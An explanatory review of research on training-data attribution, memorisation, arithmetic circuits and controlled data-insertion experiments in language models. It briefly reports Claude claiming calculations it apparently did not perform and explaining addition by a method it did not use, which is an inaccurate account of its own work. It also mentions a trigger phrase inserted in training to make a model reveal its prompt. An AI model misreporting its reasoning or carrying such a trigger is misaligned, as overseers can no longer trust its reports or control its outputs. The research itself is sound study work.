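For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct, the ending of the name contributed most for 120 drugs and the whole name for 115. For 384 others, the model didn't reliably distinguish the real name from an invented word. On whether a drug works for a particular condition, the ending contributed most for only 80 drugs and the whole name for 172. This makes sense, because an ending identifies the type of drug but often not how it differs from others of that type.

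The team used infini-gram to count how often each drug's name appears in Olmo 3's training data. The counts ranged from zero, for 37 drugs, to over a million, for 28. In the multiple-choice test, more frequent drugs tended to have lower ending scores (a rank correlation of −0.21) and higher whole-name scores (0.17). Ai2 summarises this as the model relying more on the ending when the drug is rarer. But the correlation of −0.21 is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ranks, and the ending score had no significant correlation with frequency in the questions about conditions (−0.06).

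Frequency could again be a proxy, because models might rely on a drug name's ending when it is informative, not because the drug is rare. The endings that models relied on most consistently often belonged to inhibitors, including several classes of cancer drug. Many of these drugs are fairly new, so less text mentions them, and their endings are unusually specific. Mo and colleagues checked that the correlation wasn't just due to the model recognising common drugs more confidently, but they describe this as a control, not as proof of a cause.

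Whatever the cause, relying on the ending leads the model to confuse drugs whose names end alike. Olmo 3 described antazoline as working the way naphazoline does, and credited seliciclib with trials of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". The model's explanations rarely reveal this reliance. In a sample of 70 drugs for which the ending dominated, Olmo 3 chose the right definition 56 times but mentioned the ending in only 3 of its explanations.

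Counting facts in the training data could also help explain what models leave out. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that models follow this pattern but official US drug labels do not. The paper leaves counting these facts in OLMo 2's training data to future work. Such a count would show whether the text the model learned from has the same imbalance.

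### Influence functions

Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how the probability of an answer would change if the model were retrained without a particular document. The version below is written so that a positive score means the document made the answer more likely:

$$I(x) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{answer})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a training document, and 𝓛 is the loss. A gradient (∇) lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The gradient on the right shows how training on the document would change the weights, and the one on the left shows which weights affect the answer. If the two gradients are similar, a training step that makes the document easier to predict usually makes the answer more likely too.

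The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. A single document can move a weight a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves sharply, because moving the weight there would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (1, 1) for the answer, (2, 0) for document A and (0, 1) for document B. Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, A's score becomes 2/4 = 0.5 and B's becomes 1/0.5 = 2, so B is now more influential.

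A model with 7 billion weights would need an H with 49 billion billion entries, which no computer could store. Ruis and colleagues, who applied the method to two Cohere models, therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent. They also included only the feed-forward parts of the layers and held the attention parts, which move information between tokens, fixed. Even this simplified version of H required over 300 billion numbers. They estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents.

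The formula also describes a tiny change in how much one document counts, and assumes that the effect of removing the document is proportional. The answers came from fine-tuned versions of the models, but the calculation covers only pre-training documents. It measures the probability of an answer, not whether the model gets the answer right.

To test whether the scores relate to accuracy, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on reasoning and reading tasks, removed examples according to their influence scores, and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random or chose them using a simpler score without H. This is good evidence that the method finds useful examples in fine-tuning data. The test is hard to repeat on pre-training data, where Ruis and colleagues applied the method.

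### Facts and methods

Ranking all the pre-training documents for one question would take about as much computation as pre-training itself, so Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They scored these documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions on each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The reasoning questions were simple, and the models usually got them right. They covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes and linear equations.

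They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or in code. One was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common near the top of the rankings for reasoning questions as in the full sample.

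This is some of the best evidence that models can learn a procedure from text and apply it to new numbers. The same documents tended to influence many slope questions, which strengthens the evidence. The correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, so similar wording can't be the only cause. Ruis and colleagues do think the format in which the models wrote their steps explains some of the correlation.

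The missing answers are weaker evidence, because many of them may not have been in the sample and so couldn't have appeared in the top 500. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for answers that hadn't ranked highly. They found the complete answer to only 1 of the 20 two-step sums, but individual steps for 13. For the slopes and equations, they found only three steps. The sums are the better test, because the sample contained many of their steps and these still didn't rank highly.

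The study also found that individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to how much information the answer contained. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models draw on more general knowledge when reasoning. But a memorised fact would produce a similar result if it were common enough. If thousands of pages state that 7 − 4 = 3, each has little influence, even if the model memorised the result from them. The opening date of a particular library may be on only a few pages, so each has more influence. Some of the difference between reasoning and factual answers may therefore come from how common the knowledge is.

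A more basic objection, which the paper itself raises, is that the models might retrieve their reasoning from rare documents that the sample missed, since 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of what such models learn from. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents were clearly relevant, and that it would be odd for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers, because simple arithmetic is so common. This argument is convincing for these tasks, but it wouldn't apply to an advanced proof, where the relevant documents might well be rare.

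*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides some experimental support. It trained models on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and found that this improved their later learning. This shows that practice with procedures can help with other material, but it does not show that the Cohere models learned to calculate slopes this way.

### A map of Olmo 3's corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy. For one of the reasoning questions in the Cohere study, the most influential document was unrelated to it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, tried to reduce the noise by averaging scores over large groups of documents. They used the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3.

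Removing repeats left 1.26 billion documents in the corpus. A classifier sorted most of them by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups such as "social life, question-and-answer forum". The team sampled up to 10,000 documents per group, 5.68 million in total. They scored each document by comparing its gradient with those for questions from four benchmarks, after compressing the gradients and scaling them to equal length. The work, including the later unlearning tests, took about 37,000 hours of graphics processor time, or more than four years on a single processor.

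SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two benchmarks, the social science and STEM (science and mathematics) parts of MMLU, mainly test knowledge. The team could therefore check whether the profiles differed by subject, by type of ability or both.

SocialIQA differed from the other three benchmarks. Its 576 group scores correlated with theirs at no more than 0.22, while theirs correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. So the data that helped with social science knowledge was much more like the data that helped with science than the data that helped with social reasoning. Literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer pages helped on SocialIQA, and technical documentation helped on the others.

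The "literature" result is easy to overinterpret, because the topic includes literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, and creative writing as a format had almost no effect on SocialIQA. The most influential group for SocialIQA was literature in the customer support format, an odd combination that may include pages that didn't fit well in any other category. Its score was 16 standard deviations above the average group for SocialIQA, but below average for the other three benchmarks. Its documents are short and full of "I" and "you", which fits the idea that dialogue helps. But only half of the 20 most influential groups for SocialIQA were conversational, and the rest were long explanatory texts.

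That top group also contains only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents that the team classified, or 0.003%. Sampling equally from each group gives a good estimate of how much an average document of each kind helps, but it doesn't show where the model got most of its ability, because a huge group of slightly helpful documents could contribute more in total. Matlin and colleagues chose equal samples because a proportional sample would have included too few documents from the small groups to measure their effect.

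The map also omits the collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, about 13% of the documents, because the classifier was made for web pages. Ruis and colleagues had found code to be highly influential for mathematical reasoning, so the profiles for science may lack some of their most important sources.

### Ability or style?

SocialIQA questions describe a scene from daily life, while the other three benchmarks read like school or university exams. Two texts may have similar gradients because they are written in a similar style, so conversational pages could score highly for SocialIQA whether or not they teach anything about people. This would also explain why ARC-Challenge, which is meant to test reasoning, has a profile so close to those of the knowledge tests.

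Matlin and colleagues give two partial answers to the concern about style. They report that the contrast also holds for a wider set of social, moral and conversational tests, although these may share SocialIQA's style. They also compared questions that Olmo 3 answered correctly with those it got wrong. The literature and customer support group influenced the correct answers more than the wrong ones on both reasoning benchmarks, and less on both knowledge benchmarks. Style is a less likely explanation here because questions from the same benchmark are written in much the same way, but the ones it answered correctly could still be easier or more conversational.

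Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) suggests that dialogue may contribute to reasoning beyond social situations. That conclusion seems premature with only one benchmark of scientific reasoning, especially as the top group for SocialIQA had a negative overall score on that benchmark. Ai2 does warn against treating the results as a simple recipe, such as adding literature to improve social reasoning.

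### Making the model forget

High scores don't prove that the model needed the documents, so Matlin and colleagues tried to make it forget them. Unlearning is further training that makes chosen text harder for the model to predict and is meant to preserve its other abilities. For each of the 24 topics, they had Olmo 3 unlearn either the most influential documents for a benchmark or random documents from the same topic. They did this three times, giving 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the influential documents than from unlearning the random ones.

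| Benchmark | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Matlin and colleagues call this partial validation. The test clearly worked for SocialIQA, but the effect was weak or absent for the two knowledge benchmarks, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. Even for SocialIQA, the result supports the scores only for groups of documents, not individual ones, and doesn't explain how the documents helped.

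The SocialIQA result is also not fully independent of the scores, because the team selected documents whose gradients resembled those of SocialIQA questions. Unlearning these documents pushes the weights in roughly the opposite direction from training on the questions, so it should make the model worse at SocialIQA even if the model had learned social reasoning from other text. The failures on the other benchmarks show that this damage isn't automatic, which gives the SocialIQA result some weight. But unlearning a document from a finished model is different from never having trained on it.

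The linear approximation matters most for the kind of claim the map is supposed to support. Adding or averaging scores assumes that documents contribute independently, but many are substitutes for one another. The sum of their individual effects can be far smaller than the effect of removing them all together, which may destroy an ability. Averaging over a group reduces random noise but doesn't correct this error. A more reliable test would be to train two models from scratch, one with a group of documents and one with other text in its place, and compare them on several benchmarks of social reasoning.

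## Can the weights show whether an answer was recalled or computed?

Researchers can use a model's weights to calculate influence scores, which trace an answer back to the training documents behind it. They can also follow the computation that produces the answer and intervene in it. Only Anthropic can do this with Claude, because its weights are private.

A model passes each token through a stack of layers (Llama 3 8B has 32). In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block of thousands of simple units called neurons transforms it. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. The numbers after the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

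### Reading, switching off and swapping

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) divides the methods into those that observe a model and those that intervene in it. One way to observe a model is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the running list. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the answer to a sum out of 1,000 possible numbers. In Llama 3 8B, the probes worked well only at the last token of the prompt, from layer 16 onwards. So the answer becomes readable about halfway through the network, but this would happen whether the model looked the answer up in a table or calculated it.

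Another reading method sorts questions by type, which is less useful for telling recall from computation than it may seem. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in the running list can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for facts. But a competition problem would presumably still look like mathematics even if the model had memorised the answer.

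Researchers can test whether a component helps cause an answer by changing the component's output and seeing whether the answer changes. They can switch the component off by replacing its output with zero or an average, or they can swap in its output from a different prompt, which is called activation patching. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved the output of every component, then ran it on "226 − 68 =" with one component's output replaced by the saved one. If 38 becomes more probable or 158 becomes less probable, that component carries information the answer depends on.

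Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Features for Texas were active, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed these and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only used a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the swap wouldn't have produced that answer. The team also found signs of such a link working alongside the two-step route through Texas, so the model partly recalled this answer and partly computed it.

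### Inside a subtraction

Nikankin and colleagues patched each component in turn to find the arithmetic "circuit", the small part of the network that does the work. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward blocks in the later layers produce the answer. To check that these parts are enough, the team replaced everything else with its average output and calculated

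$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(\text{circuit}) - s(\text{nothing})}{s(\text{whole model}) - s(\text{nothing})}$$

Here, s is the raw score the network gives the correct answer, divided by the highest score it gives any token. Its average over the four operations was 0.96. A circuit can reach this value and still rank a wrong number just above the right one, so s doesn't measure accuracy.

In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and a program compared the plots with types of pattern they had defined by hand, such as "the first number is even". The program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type.

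This is clearly not a lookup table, which would need a separate entry for each of the roughly 500,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 and no negative answers. The neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 of them. The model also doesn't use the school method of working through columns of digits. But Llama 3 reads 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one token per digit might work differently.

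A long enough list of hand-made categories could match almost anything, so the knock-out tests matter more than the 91%. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums where that rule applied. Accuracy on other sums fell by less. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint tested. The team found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, such as recalling memorised sums. But the first checkpoint they tested was from step 23,000 of 143,000, because the model was bad at arithmetic before that.

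The rules don't make it easy to predict which sums the model will get wrong. Sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons than sums it got right, but together those neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. On a clock face with ten hours, moving the hand six hours from 0 and then nine more leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 would fit both this account and the bag of heuristics, so the two may partly describe the same thing, but only the Clock account treats the parts as one general method.

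Networks of this kind can learn an exact method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one only to add and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases. General-purpose models seem to use a less exact method. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), they write sums from left to right and look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which carries only if the units do, so a model that uses this method may start its answer with 3 instead of 4. Predicting specific mistakes like this is stronger evidence for a proposed mechanism than fitting only the correct answers.

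### A sum inside a citation

In Lindsey and colleagues' account, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a last digit, without carrying a 1. The last digit comes from features that work like the one-digit addition table children learn. One of these features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features supply the estimate, a sum near 92.

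The 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts with no visible sum. One was a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995, the year the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The swap shows that the last digit of the citation's year came at least partly from addition, done by the same component the model uses for sums. This is some of the best internal evidence for computation in any language model. From the answer alone, most people would guess that the model had memorised the reference.

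The researchers also traced the conversation in which the model said it had carried the 1, and found the same features as when it was given the sum on its own. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition from people's explanations but learns to add by being corrected on the result, and nothing makes its explanation match its method. The explanation also came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce it, whereas steps that a model writes before its answer can help.

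Even those steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic reports that when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its features included the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. The second finding is weaker because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it could have missed the calculation.

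### Removing the flat directions

Tracing one answer at a time is slow. Merullo and colleagues instead looked for parts of the weights that are used for recitation in general. To find them, they used the curvature of the loss, which is also needed to compute influence functions.

Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorised passage is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights disrupts exact recitation. But the sharp curvature is in different directions for different passages. If one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for 999 others, and another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000, their average curvatures are 0.1 and 1. The direction used for the memorised passage is therefore flatter on average, so removing the flattest directions should remove recitation while preserving the mechanisms that many texts share.

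To rank the directions of a weight matrix W, the team ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 and recorded the inputs to W and the gradients at its output. They found the main directions of the inputs, v<sub>j</sub>, with strengths μ<sub>j</sub>, and of the gradients, u<sub>i</sub>, with strengths λ<sub>i</sub>. Each pair of directions defines one component of W, and its approximate curvature is λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>. They kept the most curved components, a set S that made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest:

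$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

They did this to two matrices in each of three layers of the 7-billion-weight model. The model recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which learns from examples of what to forget, reduced the figure to 6.0% for the training passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

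The next table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on each kind of task.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The two rows on factual questions make the most useful comparison. Both tasks require the model to understand a question and give a fact, but only one requires it to have stored the fact, and performance fell more on that task. The drop was largest for rare facts. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

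The results on mathematics are harder to interpret. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston 80 and Toulouse 160. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, word for word, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Memorised sums would explain this error, and so would a set of narrow rules. But a precise, general mechanism for addition might also use directions that little other text needs, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. Few texts depend on a flat direction, but texts that need a specialised skill can be as rare as memorised passages.

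It is also unclear how much using curvature helps. A simpler edit, which ranks directions by their size in the weight matrix and ignores the loss, did about as well on the 7-billion-weight model (3.0% and 17.5%). Curvature helped more clearly on the quotations in a 1-billion-weight model, where the curvature-based edit left 27.7% and the simpler edit left 39.6%.

### Six families compared

Most such studies use a single family of models. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of Olmo. They sampled 300,000 passages from each section of each training corpus, gave the model 32 tokens from a passage, and counted the passage as memorised if the model's next 32 tokens all matched the text.

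Across model families, larger models memorised more, at a fairly steady rate. In OLMo 2, the number of memorised passages rose from 39,219 with 1 billion weights to 60,509 with 7 billion and 96,284 with 32 billion. Also across families, random noise added at the first layer disturbed the processing of memorised passages more than that of others, which fits the idea that exact recitation depends on fragile pathways.

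The team also switched off attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how much of a memorised passage changed. In the largest Olmo 3 model, the most important fifth of heads overlapped by 97% between passages from the same section of the corpus and by 22% between passages from different sections. Chance would give 11%. About 1.4% of heads were in the top fifth for every section, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads serve memorisation itself. But they ranked heads only on memorised passages, so these heads may be needed to produce any text. In the largest Pythia and StarCoder models, no head was in the top fifth for every section.

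Other results differed between model families. StarCoder recited nearly 10% of its passages, up to 100 times the rate of the first Olmo models, though it was trained only on code, which is easy to memorise. Important heads were distributed across layers similarly within a family, including the three Olmo generations, but differently between families. An internal sign of memorisation found in Pythia therefore can't be assumed to apply to Qwen.

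The comparison by type of text is less reliable. "Structural" text, such as code, made up about 75% of what Pythia models memorised and 40 to 45% of what OLMo 2 memorised. But for Pythia this category included Enron emails and European Parliament proceedings, while for OLMo 2 a large mixed collection was counted as free text.

### Why the weights aren't enough

Chen and colleagues left out Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek because their developers don't publish the training data. They also left out Amber and Apertus, whose developers released scripts for collecting the data. Those scripts may not reproduce the same corpus years later, because web pages change and links break.

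Researchers need the training corpus to label examples as memorised or merely predictable. A study that mixes the two will find internal signs of both. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) separates "recitation" of very frequent passages from "recollection" of rare ones in Pythia, and finds that the two develop differently during training. Only counts from the corpus can tell recitation from recollection. The weights may not reveal those counts, judging by a result from image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature at a single image couldn't show how many copies of it a model had trained on.

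Merullo and colleagues could rank directions without labels, but they needed memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and to see whether the edit had worked. Famous quotations like the ones they used may partly solve this problem. Any large web corpus surely contains Churchill's most famous lines, so a model that completes one is almost certainly reciting it. We can't assume the same about an obscure test question.

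The dispute over Qwen2.5 and random rewards shows how hard it is to tell recall from computation. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a circuit in the model that retrieves memorised solutions and bypasses reasoning. Strengthening or weakening parts of it raised or lowered the scores they attribute to leaked questions. This is a kind of causal evidence the earlier tests couldn't provide. But without Qwen's training corpus, nobody can confirm which problems had leaked, so identifying this as a memory circuit still relies on indirect evidence.

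### Does a circuit explain more than its prompts?

Researchers find a circuit by testing a model on a chosen set of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used bare sums that the model had answered correctly. Recent papers disagree about whether the same circuit also handles sums in word problems or other wordings.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked at small models on simple tasks such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. Different sentence patterns produced different circuits, and for GPT-2 the patterns fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They argue that because a task can be worded in endless ways, a complete circuit for it "may be an unattainable goal".

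Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn against inferring too much from a circuit's structure. They had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words, varied how common the words were in the Pile, and found 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches on words of the same frequency, and connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search apparently picks one of many equivalent routes through the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes such variation to the search having to keep some connections and drop others, which turns small fluctuations in their scores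 into large differences in structure.

The method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In the six models where direct tests had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the circuits differed in both structure and function. This is encouraging for distinguishing recall from other processing, although a model trained to have two separate modes is an easy case.

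The two papers don't contradict each other outright, because one varied how the prompts were phrased and the other only swapped words within the same phrasing. Wu and colleagues mainly measured how much the circuits overlap, which by the other paper's argument can't establish that the model is doing something different. Settling the question would require testing whether a circuit found with one phrasing also works with another. Wu and colleagues describe one case where it didn't, in which a change that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones. Until someone tests this systematically, it seems safest to treat a circuit as an explanation of only the prompts used to find it.

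Claims about how language models in general do arithmetic or reason need the same caution. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are the successes. Anthropic says a person needed several hours to understand how the model handled one prompt of a few dozen words. Reasoning that runs to 20,000 tokens before an answer is far too long to analyze this way.

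## What do training runs designed as experiments add?

With a published corpus, researchers can count how often a sum, a drug name or a test question appears in a model's training data. They can't tell from the counts what the model would have done without those examples, because nobody assigned the counts at random. For example, a sentence that occurs often may also be simple, and a model might reproduce it because of the repetition, the simplicity or both.

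Changing the training data turns the question into an experiment. Researchers take texts that the corpus doesn't contain, choose at random which ones to insert and how many times, and train the model. If G<sub>k</sub> is the group of texts they inserted k times, and Y(x) is the model's score on text x, the estimated effect of k copies is

$$\hat\tau_k = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{x\in G_k} Y(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G_0|}\sum_{x\in G_0} Y(x)$$

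Random choice makes the groups similar on average in difficulty, length, date and style, so a difference too large for chance must come from the insertion. Counterfactual memorisation compares hundreds of models on the same document. Random insertion needs only one model because it compares many documents, but it measures an average effect for a kind of text and can't show whether the model would have answered a particular question without having seen it.

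### Copies inserted at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text. The "standard" model in each pair was trained only on that text, while the "perturbed" model's training data could also include book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. The team inserted each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (with fewer options for small datasets). To keep these counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts. The models have 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The inserted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the perturbed models were no worse in general ability than the standard ones.

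In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on inserted questions from three benchmarks. Accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmarks mostly didn't improve.

The clearest sign of recall came from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences in which changing one word can reverse the answer. In "Anna lent Maria money because ___ was rich", the blank is Anna, but if "rich" becomes "broke", it is Maria. The perturbed models did worse on the altered version of a sentence they had seen than on new sentences, as expected if they were repeating the old answer. Accuracy also fell as the number of copies rose when the team inserted sentences as multiple-choice questions but tested them as fill-in-the-blank questions.

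The biographies show how a model can store a fact without always being able to retrieve it. Many of their details were random, so the model couldn't guess them. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model with the smaller corpus supplied a missing detail nearly every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse with only the person's name. With many copies, a model trained on reworded biographies did better from the name alone than one trained on exact copies. Varied wording apparently makes a fact easier to retrieve in a new context. But a model trained on reworded questions from the MMLU benchmark failed to answer the originals, whereas fine-tuning Olmo 3 on rewritten mysteries with worked reasoning had raised its score.

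Hubble also helps explain why Llama 3.1 could recite *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure old books equally often, the smaller models memorised both about equally well, and the larger ones did only slightly better on the popular books. So a book's popularity probably matters mainly because more copies of popular books end up in the corpus.

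Random insertion also provides matched members and non-members, which many tests of membership inference lacked. The table shows the AUC of the simple loss score for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from obscure books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 |
| Biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 |
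| MMLU questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 |

The near-random results for single copies agree with those on the Pile. The method works almost perfectly at 64 copies, so it fails on ordinary documents because the trace they leave is too faint, rather than because the score is flawed.

### Ten experiments in one run

Training the Hubble models took about 200,000 graphics processor hours. Few research groups have that much processor time for every question, so in *Train Once, Answer All*, Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk combined ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained the 1.5-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8% of those tokens. The original OLMo 2 model, which had trained on the same text in the same order without the changes, served as the control.

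The insertions included descriptions of fictional entities, answers to benchmark questions, strings of rare tokens and a trigger phrase meant to make the model reveal its prompt. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reached the same broad conclusions, though the sizes of the effects could differ. For example, the new model completed 74.4% of the passages in the repeat of Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment, compared with about 40% in the original.

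One of the new experiments tested reasoning. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training data with computer-generated word problems whose solutions had a known number of steps. The model became much better at such problems than the control. It also showed a small but statistically significant improvement on problems that needed more steps than any it had practised. The two models shared the rest of their training data, so the inserted problems must have taught something that the model could extend. When the team trained models of other sizes, the ability appeared at 546 million weights but not at 179 million.

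Another experiment tested how often a model must see a fact to learn it. Every 1,000 training steps, a program checked the probability the model assigned to certain facts about the fictional entities, then adjusted the number of mentions in the upcoming data accordingly. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the entities correctly.

Sharing a run is only valid if the experiments don't affect one another. If Y<sub>i</sub> is the outcome of experiment i, and T is any set of the other experiments, independence requires

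$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

This means the outcome of an experiment has the same probability distribution whether it runs alone or with the others. Checking every combination would require over a thousand training runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead took a saved OLMo 2 checkpoint and trained it briefly with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment. They measured the outcomes of the other experiments, repeated this for each experiment, and then inserted the material from all the experiments together.

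The researchers used benchmarks to test whether this method could detect interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference between the ten experiments, although the method wasn't suitable for the one on verbatim completion. A short test can miss effects that build up slowly or that appear only when several experiments interact, but the successful replications offer some reassurance. On 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, the altered model scored 55.15% and the control 55.51%.

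The ARC result is a reason for some caution about Hubble. Wei and colleagues checked that books, biographies and benchmarks didn't interfere with one another by training separate models on each category. But they inserted several benchmarks together, so that check can't rule out effects between benchmarks. Large effects are less likely, though, because the dose was much smaller.

### Models forget leaked questions

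Finding a test question in the corpus doesn't prove that the finished model remembers it. In the ten-experiment run, the model scored about one percentage point higher on questions it had seen four times than on questions it hadn't seen, and 19 points higher on those it had seen 144 times. Measurements during training showed that the model forgot much of what it had gained from the leaked answers.

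Hubble's timing experiments, on models with 1 billion weights, show that memorisation depends strongly on when in training the model sees a text. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them by any of the team's tests. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when the copies were spread over the whole run.

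A test question that appears a few times early in a web crawl may add almost nothing to a model's score. If the model gets it right, it probably worked out the answer or learned it elsewhere. A leak near the end of training is more worrying, and developers tend to put exam-like material there, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. A list of matching documents would therefore be more informative if it included when the model saw them. But these tests can miss weaker traces. In some of Hubble's results, the loss revealed memorisation after four copies of a text, while a test of exact recitation didn't detect it until 16.

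More training text also weakens memorisation. Hubble's larger models generally memorised the same inserted copies less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The copies made up a smaller share of the larger corpus and were also further apart, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

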